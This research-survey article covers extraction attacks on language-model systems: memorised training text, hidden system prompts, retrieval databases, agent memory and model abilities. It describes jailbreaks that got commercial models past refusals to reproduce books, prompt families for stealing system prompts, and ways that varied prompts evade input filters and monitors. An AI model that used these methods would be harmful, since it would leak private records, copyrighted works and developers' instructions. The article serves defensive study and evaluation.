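# Prompt diversity in extraction attacks on language-model systems

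## Extraction attacks and the defences they meet

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Most people use one by sending prompts through a chat window or a programming interface and reading the answers. An extraction attack uses the same channel to recover something the system's owner means to withhold. The attacker sends queries, often a great many, and assembles the protected material from the answers, without breaking into a server.

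The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists four protected assets that an extraction attacker may want: personal information from the training data, sensitive records in a connected database, the developer's hidden instructions, and features of the model itself.

### What attackers try to recover

A trained model contains numerical weights rather than a library of documents. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights as a store of statistical relationships, which for some works are strong enough that the model can generate the work again. Researchers call this memorisation. The usual test, explained in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a 100-token passage from the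 training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The amount memorised varies enormously between works. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation of 200 books in models with public weights and found that, in extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book.

Reproducing memorised text can harm the people who own it. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors, arguing that simple user queries returned the lyrics largely verbatim. A Munich court essentially upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages in November 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's note on the ruling, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the dispute as pending before the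 higher regional court.

A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. Suppose the instructions for a shop's AI assistant state the largest refund it may grant without a human check. A customer who recovers them knows how much to ask for. A leaked prompt can also weaken safety controls and help an attacker aim later attacks, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). OWASP, a software-security project, includes "hidden context exposure" in its 2026 list of the top ten risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

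In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up stored documents and gives them to the model with the user's query. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, built test systems on medical questions that patients had sent to doctors and on the internal email of the energy company Enron. A successful attack could let a stranger read what a patient wrote to a doctor. Many agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also store earlier users' instructions and the solutions the agent produced. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that an outsider could extract these private records through queries. Extraction methods for document systems cannot be applied to agents unchanged, because an agent's last step may be an action rather than text.

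The remaining asset is what the model can do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the attack formally. The attacker sends N prompts x₁, …, x_N to a target model M and keeps each pair of prompt and answer. They then train a surrogate model M′, choosing the one that minimises

Σᵢ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the two answers differ. A rival can in this way approach the abilities of an expensive model for the price of the queries and a much smaller training run. AI companies and governments have reported such copying, under the name of distillation, on a large scale. NIST uses "model extraction" more narrowly, for attempts to learn a model's weights or architecture, and cites work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered one layer of commercial models (up to symmetries) through queries alone.

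### Extraction, jailbreaking and prompt injection

Discussions of security often conflate extraction with jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output, such as its training to refuse certain requests. Prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a user, or a third party who controls a web page or document that the system reads, can insert their own commands. Both terms describe ways to bypass a control, whereas extraction is defined by what the attacker obtains. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish the attacks by direction. A jailbreak goes from data to model, because crafted data changes how the model behaves. Training-data extraction goes from model to data, and the copying of abilities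 goes from one model to another.

An attacker may use a jailbreak or an injection to extract something, but Nayan and colleagues point out that success at one of these does not establish success at another. Ahmed and colleagues found that extraction can succeed without a jailbreak, and that a jailbreak can succeed but lead to very little extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers jailbroke them. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter. These are single runs with different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the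 models, and most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

The goals also differ in shape. Someone who wants one forbidden answer needs one prompt that works, and 999 failures before it cost only time. Extraction often needs many different pieces. Take a clinic whose assistant can look up 1,000 patient records and passes three of them to the model for each query. One attacker sends ten queries, and every one brings out the same three records. The attack success rate, the share of single queries that obtain protected content, is 100%, yet the coverage, the share of the whole asset recovered by all the queries together, is 0.3%. Another attacker fails on five queries out of ten but gets three new records from each of the others. Their success rate is only 50%, and their coverage is 1.5%. In symbols, if D is the set of protected records and Aₜ the set of records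 that query t brings out, then

coverage = |(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_T) ∩ D| / |D|.

The union counts each record once, so the value of a query depends on which others the attacker has sent, and the best single prompt's result is a poor guide to how much the whole set extracts. The composite extraction rate likewise counts an item if at least one of several prompts or model versions recovers it. System prompts are a partial exception because they are short and one lucky answer may contain the whole text.

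### How a query reaches a stored record

Most of these attackers have only black-box access, meaning they can submit prompts and read outputs but can't see the model's internals. A visitor to the clinic's website has this kind of access. NIST notes that black-box access varies, since some interfaces also return word probabilities or let the user adjust how the model chooses among words.

The other limit is the query budget, the number of queries an attacker may send or a test allows, which can decide the result. In their runs on *Harry Potter*, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 to jailbreak GPT-4.1, under a ceiling of 10,000. With a ceiling of 1,000, they would have recorded no extraction from GPT-4.1.

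To find documents that bear on a query, a RAG system turns both into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a query about knee pain after running have the embedding a = (3, 4), a record about a jogger's sore knee b = (4, 3), and a record about an unpaid bill c = (4, −3). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings:

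cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96 for the query and the jogger's record, and (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0 for the query and the bill. A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

The system then ranks the records by similarity and passes the top k to the model. If k is 3 and the best scores are 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.38, the model receives the first three records. With 100 queries, an attacker can therefore retrieve at most 300 records, and only if no two queries return the same one. Plain top-k retrieval always returns k records, even for a query unrelated to any of them.

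### Where a defence can stop the query

Suppose someone sends the clinic's assistant a query meant to extract another patient's consultation. A well-defended system can stop the attack at five points.

The first defence a request meets is an input filter, which classifies the request. It usually has access only to the request's text, not to the records the query will retrieve or the answer that will follow. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a language model acting as an input filter rejected most queries from five of six attack methods. It was ineffective against the sixth, which used queries that read like ordinary questions.

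The next defence is the retrieval threshold, a minimum similarity that a record must reach in addition to ranking in the top k. With a threshold of 0.5, the example above would send two records to the model instead of three. The check requires no judgement about the sender's intent. It removes records that match the query poorly, but it still returns records that match well, even to an attacker. When Qi and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.3, retrieval fell notably for four of the six methods. At 0.5 and above, it fell close to zero for nearly all of them. But as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the system also lost more of the records that legitimate users needed. The threshold does not protect the other assets, because a system prompt is already in the model's context and memorised text is in its weights.

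The model may then refuse. Its input contains the developer's instructions, the retrieved records and the conversation so far, which is far more context than a filter on the request has, but it normally has no record of what the same person asked in other conversations. It is also the component that the attacker is trying to steer. Qi and colleagues found that instructing the model not to reveal raw or private text lowered the attacks' success rate in most settings. Instructing it to summarise reduced copying under every attack, although a summary can still disclose a diagnosis.

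An output filter checks the finished answer. To protect a system prompt, the provider can compare the answer with the prompt's text, for example by looking for shared runs of words. Nayan and colleagues tested such a filter on four open models against PLeak, an automated prompt-stealing attack. The filter cut the share of cases in which the attacker's reconstruction contained the whole true prompt from 0.74–0.97 to 0.09–0.29. The average similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, stayed between 0.41 and 0.61. The filter was much better at catching copies than paraphrases. NIST judges that no defence of this sort has yet proved rigorous.

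Monitoring examines the series of queries, which the other four defences miss. Ten questions may each look harmless but together keep returning to the same hidden text. Detection is delayed because monitoring needs a series to judge, and by then the early queries have been answered. The detector that Nayan and colleagues built analyses related queries only once 30 have accumulated, and relies on a single-prompt classifier until then. It also works within one session and does not cover collusion between accounts. Account-level measures reach further. NIST mentions bans, identity checks and caps on total queries, and warns that restrictions on use can hinder legitimate users. Monitoring also includes methods that judge a batch of prompts as a group.

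Defending a model's abilities against extraction depends almost entirely on monitoring, because no single exchange contains anything for a filter to catch. For example, a request for help with a proof and a correct proof in reply are both ordinary.

### Two reasons to vary the prompts

An attacker may vary prompts to reach different content, because a query about knees retrieves records about knees, and the opening of one novel does not bring out the text of another. In the benchmark of Qi and colleagues, one method had a language model write every query from the same instruction. The queries were so similar that they kept retrieving the same records, and only 11.7% of what they retrieved was distinct target material. A method that steered each query away from what it had already found reached 60.9%. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe a broad and diverse set of inputs as the basis for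 copying a model's general behaviour.

The other reason to vary prompts is to avoid recognition by a defence tuned to known ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets and tested them both on new examples from the training datasets and on a dataset left out of training. AUC, a measure of how reliably a classifier scores malicious prompts above harmless ones, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the new examples from the training datasets. This was partly because 28–44% of the features the classifiers relied on most were signs of a particular dataset rather than of malice. Ready-made filters also perform unevenly. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, PromptGuard caught about 95% of the prompts from one family of attacks and about 35% from another. Neither result involves an attacker deliberately trying to look unfamiliar to the filter, so both may understate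 the problem.

Varying prompts can serve one of these two reasons without serving the other. A hundred rewordings of a request for one patient's record may get past a filter that recognises only some of them, but they can recover only that record. If the requests instead share one wording and each name a different patient, they can recover a hundred records, but a filter that recognises the wording can stop them all. A system prompt offers little different content to reach, so attackers who target one vary their prompts mainly to avoid recognition. An attacker who targets an archive or a model's abilities would recover very little without varying the content requested, even if there were no defence.

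## Why one prompt understates what can be extracted

Varying the prompt can help even an attacker who wants only one passage and already has its opening words. A model that fails to continue a memorised paragraph from a long opening may continue it from a shorter one, and an older version of the model may succeed where the current one fails. A test that tries each passage once misses these cases, and *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measures how many.

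### Counting a passage if any prompt recovers it

More and colleagues extend the usual test for memorisation, in which a model has to continue a training text, to several prompts and several versions of a model. A passage is "composite discoverably memorised" if at least one prompt on at least one version reproduces it:

CDM(G, F, p ‖ x) = max 1[Genᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x], taken over every Genᵢ in G and every Fⱼ in F.

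Here x is the passage the attacker wants, p is the training text before it, and ‖ joins the two. G is the set of model versions, and Genᵢ turns a prompt into the text that version i generates. F is the set of prompt modifiers, and each Fⱼ changes p, for example by shortening it. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any combination of model version and modifier makes the statement true. The composite extraction rate is the average of CDM over all tested passages.

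In this invented example, 1 marks a passage that a setup recovers:

| Passage | Newer model, long prompt | Newer model, short prompt | Older model, long prompt | At least one setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The best single setup recovers 60% of the passages, and all three together recover 80%. The short prompt and the older model each recover two passages, but only the short prompt adds to the total, because the newer model's long prompt already recovers the older model's two, A and B. In general, the composite rate is at least as high as the best single rate and no higher than the sum of the single rates. The more the recovered passages overlap, the closer it is to the best single rate.

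Passage D is an example of what More and colleagues call churn. The long prompt is stronger overall but misses this passage, which the weaker prompt recovers. Without churn, the extra prompts would add nothing, because the strongest setup would recover everything the others did.

### How much churn there is

To measure churn, the researchers needed models whose training data they could inspect, so they used Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes with copies (checkpoints) saved throughout training. They drew 100,000 sequences at random from the first 100,000 training steps and tested only checkpoints from step 100,000 onward, so every tested model had already been trained on all the sequences. By default, they ran the usual 50-token test on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They repeated part of the work on OLMo, another open model family, and got similar results.

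Longer prompts extracted more training data, as earlier research had found, but combining the results from ten prompt lengths yielded noticeably more than the longest, 500-token prompts alone. Most of the recovered passages appeared at every length, but each length also recovered some that no other did. Inserting random noise into the prompt sharply reduced extraction, while placing noise before the prompt reduced it less and recovered some new passages. Changing only the prompt increased the amount extracted by over 20%. This required no further knowledge of the training data, since anyone who has the 500-token opening of a passage can shorten it.

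The differences between models were larger. The 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered a substantial number of passages that the 12-billion-parameter model missed, and the combined rate stayed high when the researchers left the largest model out. Of the three kinds of variation, combining checkpoints raised the rate most on its own, to more than 1.5 times that of one checkpoint. Combining any two kinds raised the rate to two to three times that of the standard setup. Adding the third raised it further, but by less.

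Developers often remove duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Deduplication lowered extraction here too, but churn remained. In the paper's 2024 version, More and colleagues report that the composite rate for models trained on deduplicated data equalled the best single rate for models trained on the ordinary data. A developer who deduplicated the data and then tested with many prompts could therefore see no improvement over an earlier single-prompt test, even though the model had improved.

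The researchers also tested whether the models would reveal 2,000 personal details from the training data. They gave the models the text leading up to each detail and counted a success if the correct detail appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup recovered 22.16% of the details, the five model sizes together recovered 30.97%, and the checkpoints together recovered 33.07%. The researchers did not vary the prompts in this test, so these gains come entirely from using several models.

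Some of the recovered details may also be good guesses. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that many short names, such as "United States of America", are so common that a model can produce them without having memorised the sentence they appear in. More and colleagues report no comparison with personal details from text the models had never seen, so it is uncertain what share of the recovered details the models had memorised.

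The checkpoint result is also hard to apply to commercial services. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, and the researchers could choose among many saved copies. A company's successive releases may differ in training data, as the researchers acknowledge, and customers can use only the versions it offers.

### Production models

Pythia and OLMo are base models. They have not had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and, in commercial products, to refuse some of them. A base model given the first half of a paragraph will normally continue it. A chat model may respond with a comment, a summary or a refusal, even if it has memorised the text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured memorisation fell substantially in all three instruction-tuned models tested when the opening of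 a passage was placed inside chat formatting. More and colleagues describe one of their case studies as an attack on closed models, but it used LLaMA-2 70B, whose weights are public. The case study also tested whether the model could pick out an original passage among paraphrases, which is easier than reproducing one.

The evidence on commercial models is mixed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 81 books and found no copied stretch longer than 26 words. Ahmed and colleagues recovered at least 94% of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two in copyright and two in the public domain. When their 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, their procedure still worked on some of the systems they had tested. So a low result from an ordinary request to a chat model is weak evidence that the model has memorised little. Developers have since released newer models,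 and these figures may not apply to them.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports that GPT-4o and two other models reproduced far more text after fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. The headline figures reach 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest copied stretches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but rejects the headline figures. Those figures count any match of five or more consecutive words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Five-word phrases can match by coincidence, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have supplied some of the wording. The figures also pool the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt, so a book of 300 excerpts gives 30,000 outputs, about 100 times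 as much text as the book itself.

Cooper's objection applies to any composite measure, because a measure that counts a passage as extracted after one success also counts it after one false match. If a loose criterion wrongly accepts one output in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false match is 9.5% after 100 outputs and 63% after 1,000. A test that combines more prompts therefore needs a stricter definition of a match.

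### Repeating a prompt and changing it

The composite rates don't show whether sending several different prompts extracts more than sending one prompt the same number of times. Repeating a prompt can produce a different answer because language models usually choose each next token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. More and colleagues compared their combinations with single setups, not with the same number of repeated samples from the best setup.

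Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, worked out what repetition alone can do. Let p now stand for the probability that one answer reproduces the target. The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of success on each try, p, is 1%, and the number of tries, n, is 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 95% chance takes 299 tries.

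The usual test for memorisation uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A single step where the correct token is not ranked first can make it miss a memorised passage. Hayes and colleagues describe a 50-token passage for which the correct token was the model's first choice at every step but one, where it was the second choice. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that step and never recovered the passage. With random sampling, the same prompt produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

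They then tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited sampling could have extracted 9.04%. Sampling can also change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of samples. For someone who can send only a few queries, though, the greedy rate may overstate the danger. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, sampling needed more than 169 tries per email to match the greedy rate when each email counted as extracted only if its chance of recovery was at least 99.9%.

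Repeating a prompt does not change p, the probability that the model outputs the passage, but a new prompt can change it a great deal. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model outputs the whole passage about 61% of the time. If a change to the prompt lowers each token's probability to 90%, the model outputs the whole passage about 0.5% of the time.

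Suppose one prompt produces passage X 10% of the time and never produces passage Y, while a second prompt produces Y 10% of the time and never produces X. A hundred tries with the first prompt will almost certainly recover X but will never recover Y. Fifty tries with each prompt have a 99.5% chance of recovering each passage. If the second prompt produced neither passage, its fifty tries would be wasted, so varying the prompts helps only when the new ones raise the chance of recovering something the old ones miss.

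Real prompts overlap much more than these two, because they draw on the same memorised text. Satvaty and colleagues measured this on 50,000 passages by placing nothing, a related document or an unrelated document before the opening words. They counted a passage as exposed if the probability of its next 32 tokens was above about one in nine million. Most exposed passages were exposed in all three conditions, especially when the opening was long. Almost all the passages that changed status were near the threshold. Adding a document usually moved them below it, but it also moved some above it, and a test without the document would have missed those.

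This correlation affects how much a tester can expect to gain from adding prompts. Suppose two prompts each recover 40% of a set of passages. If their successes were independent, together they would recover 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If both recover the same easy passages, together they still recover 40%. The formula for repeated sampling can overestimate recovery in the same way if p is an average over many passages. Suppose a prompt recovers ten of 1,000 passages on every try and never recovers the other 990. The average p is 1%, so the formula predicts that a hundred tries per passage will recover about 63% of the passages, but they will recover only those ten, or 1%.

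### Would enough prompts extract anything?

More and colleagues argue that trying more prompts will not extract text a model never learned. They cite Schwarzschild and colleagues, who used an automated search for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence and reported no success with sentences from outside the training data. This matters because the composite rate counts a text as extracted after one success. If a long enough list of prompts could extract any text, the rate would measure how long the tester kept trying and reveal little about what the model had memorised.

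*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) weakens that evidence. A modified version of the search, run on Llama 2 13B, found a 22-token prompt that made the model produce a 23-token remark by a basketball player. The player made the remark in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The prompt contained several of the remark's own words. The search could find it because it started from the remark, so an attacker who does not already know a secret cannot use the search to extract it.

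So the reply holds only for prompts that do not contain the answer. The clearest exception is a request to repeat a given text. Cooper and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned OLMo model repeated verbatim 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages outside it, so success with such a prompt is not evidence of memorisation.

Running the same prompts on similar text that the model cannot have seen helps show how many matches are ordinary prediction. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia entries from before and after the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the older passages, against a false-match rate of 1.84% based on the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Hayes and colleagues ran a similar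 check on emails from outside the training data. After 500,000 samples per email, 4.4% of the Enron examples had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails. These results suggest that even a very large number of tries recovers little that the model has not learned, as long as the passages are long enough and the prompts do not reveal their contents.

The number of tries also limits how much memorised text an attacker can extract. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because the model gives those parts a higher probability than it gives any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the book was likely enough to appear word for word within 100,000 samples. The highest cut-off they used to count a passage as memorised, across different books, was a probability of 10⁻²¹.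 At 1,000 queries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce a passage that unlikely with 95% confidence. Another prompt might raise a passage's probability, so 12.3% is not an upper limit for every attack.

An attacker could realistically send 100,000 queries. More and colleagues note that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid access to GPT-4 allowed 500 queries a minute, so 100,000 would take three hours and twenty minutes. However, each further query adds less. If p is 1%, the first query has a 1% chance of producing the first success, and the hundredth has a 0.37% chance, because an earlier query has probably succeeded already. New prompts also add less as the easily recovered passages are used up.

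With a fixed amount of compute, an attacker might still do better with several setups that each use little of it than with the one that uses the most. More and colleagues found this when they compared combinations that used equal compute. But they identified the best combination by trying them all and checking the results against the training data. A real attacker would have to choose without that check, so the advantage in practice is probably smaller. Someone testing a model before release can check against the training data, so the result is a good reason for them to test the smaller and older versions as well as the largest.

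The attacker must also tell true text from invention. In the 2024 version of their paper, More and colleagues say that a real attacker would have to justify the checking as well as the extra queries. Their own experiments avoided this problem by using the original text. Suppose 100 answers contain 100 different phone numbers for the same person, and one is right. A researcher who knows the right number would count this as a successful extraction, but a stranger would have to call the numbers to find it. Hayes and colleagues point out that outsiders can verify some secrets, including phone and credit card numbers, so this protection is weak when an answer is easy to check. It is stronger for a private remark in an email, which a stranger may have no way to confirm. A publisher looking for copies of its own novel can compare every answer with the book.

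## What makes a set of prompts varied

Prompts can differ in wording, topic and approach. The topic is the subject of the prompt, such as a sore knee or an unpaid bill. The approach is how the prompt is meant to obtain protected content, such as through a direct request, a request presented as part of a story, or a request for the content in an unusual format. A prompt family is a group of prompts that use the same approach, even if their wording differs.

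A set of prompts can vary in one of these respects and hardly at all in the others. Rewordings of a question about knee pain use different words, but their embeddings are close together, so the system keeps retrieving much the same records. Random strings have almost no words in common, yet in tests by Qi and colleagues they also tended to retrieve the same records repeatedly, because their embeddings fit poorly with those of natural text.

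An attacker may also choose each new query to be as different as possible from the records already retrieved. This does not guarantee variety either, because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the queries can all be far from those records and still be nearly identical to one another.

An attack's approach is harder to recognise than its wording or topic. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied prompt injection through emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. Two injected texts can use the same approach but share almost no words, because a comparison of the full texts mostly reflects names, addresses and account numbers. A single text can also combine several approaches. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe attacks on different subjects that all followed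 nearly the same pattern.

It is not always clear whether two prompts differ in wording or in approach. Translating a prompt changes every word, but some catalogues of attacks list translation as a separate approach. The number of families in a set therefore depends partly on which catalogue is used.

### Four ways to measure variety

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. BLEU scores a text by the share of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against all the others and takes the average. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, define it for a set P of n prompts as

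Self-BLEU(P) = (1/n) Σₖ BLEU₄(pₖ, P \ {pₖ}).

Identical prompts have a self-BLEU score of 1, and a lower score means more varied wording. Some studies, including *PersonaTeaming* (2026), count only single words and ignore their order, so self-BLEU scores from different studies may not be comparable.

Mean pairwise embedding distance measures differences in meaning. If eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, then

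D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs.

For the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every prompt to every other. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The score is

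VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two prompts are similar at all, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. A score of 5 means the set is as varied as five completely different prompts.

The remaining measure is the number of distinct items the prompts reach, which is the size of the union in the coverage formula, |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_T|.

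These measures can disagree even about very small sets. Here are three invented sets of four questions to the clinic's assistant, which passes three records to the model for each query:

- **Rewordings** contains four versions of one question, with no words in common. Any two have a similarity of 0.9, and all four retrieve the same three records.
- **Template** asks what helps a sore knee, a sore throat, a sore back and a sore eye. Each question has five words, of which only the last changes. Any two have a similarity of 0.4, and each retrieves three records of its own.
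- **Copies** contains two unrelated questions, each sent twice.

| Set | Self-BLEU | Mean distance | Vendi score | Distinct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 0 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Template | 0.67 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Copies | 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 6 |

In Template, each question shares four of its five words with the others, three of its four two-word sequences, two of its three three-word sequences and one of its two four-word sequences. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^¼, or about 0.67. The eigenvalues for Template are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which give a Vendi score of about 3.3.

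Rewordings is the most varied set by self-BLEU but reaches the fewest records, while Copies is the most varied by mean distance even though half of its queries are wasted. Duplicates barely lower the mean distance because it averages over all pairs, and most pairs still consist of unrelated prompts. If 100 prompts fall into ten unrelated groups of ten identical prompts, the mean distance is 0.91, compared with 1 if all 100 are unrelated. The Vendi score is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

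Friedman and Dieng found the same disagreement in real data when they compared programs that generate new molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by mean distance but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, some more sensitive to duplicates and others to rare items, and recommends reporting one of each kind.

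Self-BLEU is the measure to use for checking whether prompts keep repeating phrases that a filter could recognise. Mean distance shows how much two random prompts differ in meaning on average, and the Vendi score shows the effective number of different prompts in the set. Only the count of distinct items shows what the prompts reached in a particular system. The Vendi score ranks the three sets above in the same order as that count, but the two rankings can differ. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can have a high Vendi score, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of quality. For an extraction test, the natural choice is how much the prompts recover.

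Prompt length can also distort these comparisons. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured distances between prompts with the same goal, all written by a model not yet trained as an attacker. The mean distance was 0.24–0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20–0.21 for the longest. A set of prompts can therefore appear to lose variety simply because the prompts have grown longer.

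None of the four measures identifies the approach an attack takes, so researchers have devised others. Tava wrote short descriptions of seven families and assigned each successful attack to the description with the nearest embedding. Each attack therefore gets one label, even if it combines several approaches. He and colleagues had a language model explain how each attack worked without mentioning task details, then reduced the explanations to a small set of recurring components. Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each prompt's embedding that reflected its goal and compared what was left, which they treat as style.

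*Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) averages three scores for variety, one each for wording, meaning and strategy, with a model judging strategy. The average doesn't show which kind of variety is present. A set of prompts that scores 0.9 for wording and 0.3 for each of the others gets the same average as a set that scores 0.5 for all three.

### How researchers obtain varied prompts

The simplest way to vary prompts is to write a few by hand and have a language model paraphrase them. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) wrote five queries for extracting system prompts and had GPT-4 produce 100 paraphrases. The five handwritten queries alone extracted most of the system prompts in a development set. In the main tests, the researchers sent all 105 queries to each system except GPT-4, for which they used only the 15 that had worked best in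 development, to save money.

Each query produced a candidate for the hidden prompt, but some candidates were made up. Zhang and colleagues used agreement to choose among them, since text that several queries produce is less likely to be made up. They trained a small language model on 16,000 earlier extractions to estimate how much of the hidden prompt each candidate contained, based on the other candidates. Their final guess was the candidate with the highest estimate.

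They tested 11 models with system prompts from three sources. A guess counted as correct if it contained at least 90% of the hidden prompt's tokens in the right order. By that standard, they extracted 67.9% of the prompts from the most resistant model, Alpaca-7B, and 95.2% from the least resistant, Llama-2-chat-70B. Guesses with a high confidence estimate were usually right.

Although the paraphrases all targeted the same short text, they gave the attacker more chances to obtain it and a way to check the result by comparing responses, without knowing the answer. The check would be weaker if similar queries led the model to invent the same false text, which is a reason to prefer agreement between different families of prompts over agreement between paraphrases.

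Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the *Raccoon* benchmark to cover a variety of approaches. They started from two large collections of attempts to manipulate language models, removed the types irrelevant to extracting system prompts and merged the overly specific ones, which left 14 categories. They first tried to fill these from an existing dataset of 569 extraction prompts, but most of its prompts belonged to a few categories, so even a large collection of attacks may contain few approaches. Two of the researchers then drafted at least five examples for each category, and the team kept three per category, for a total of 42.

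One study tested 42 prompts on seven models, using the instructions of 197 customised versions of ChatGPT. An attack succeeded if the answer contained more than 80% of the hidden text, in order. The most successful prompt worked 84% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 and 95% of the time on Llama-2-70b-chat, so a test with only the strongest prompt would have found both models highly vulnerable. But only one category of prompts (7% of the categories) contained a prompt that worked more than half the time on the GPT-3.5 version, compared with 87% of the categories on Llama. Blocking that one category would have solved most of the problem on the GPT-3.5 version but very little of it on Llama.

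Wang and colleagues also added protective instructions to the hidden prompts. This cut the best attack prompt's success rate from 99% to 3% on GPT-4, but only from 95% to 90% on Llama. These models are now old. The researchers had also discarded ineffective prompts beforehand, so the figures are for strong examples of each category, not typical ones.

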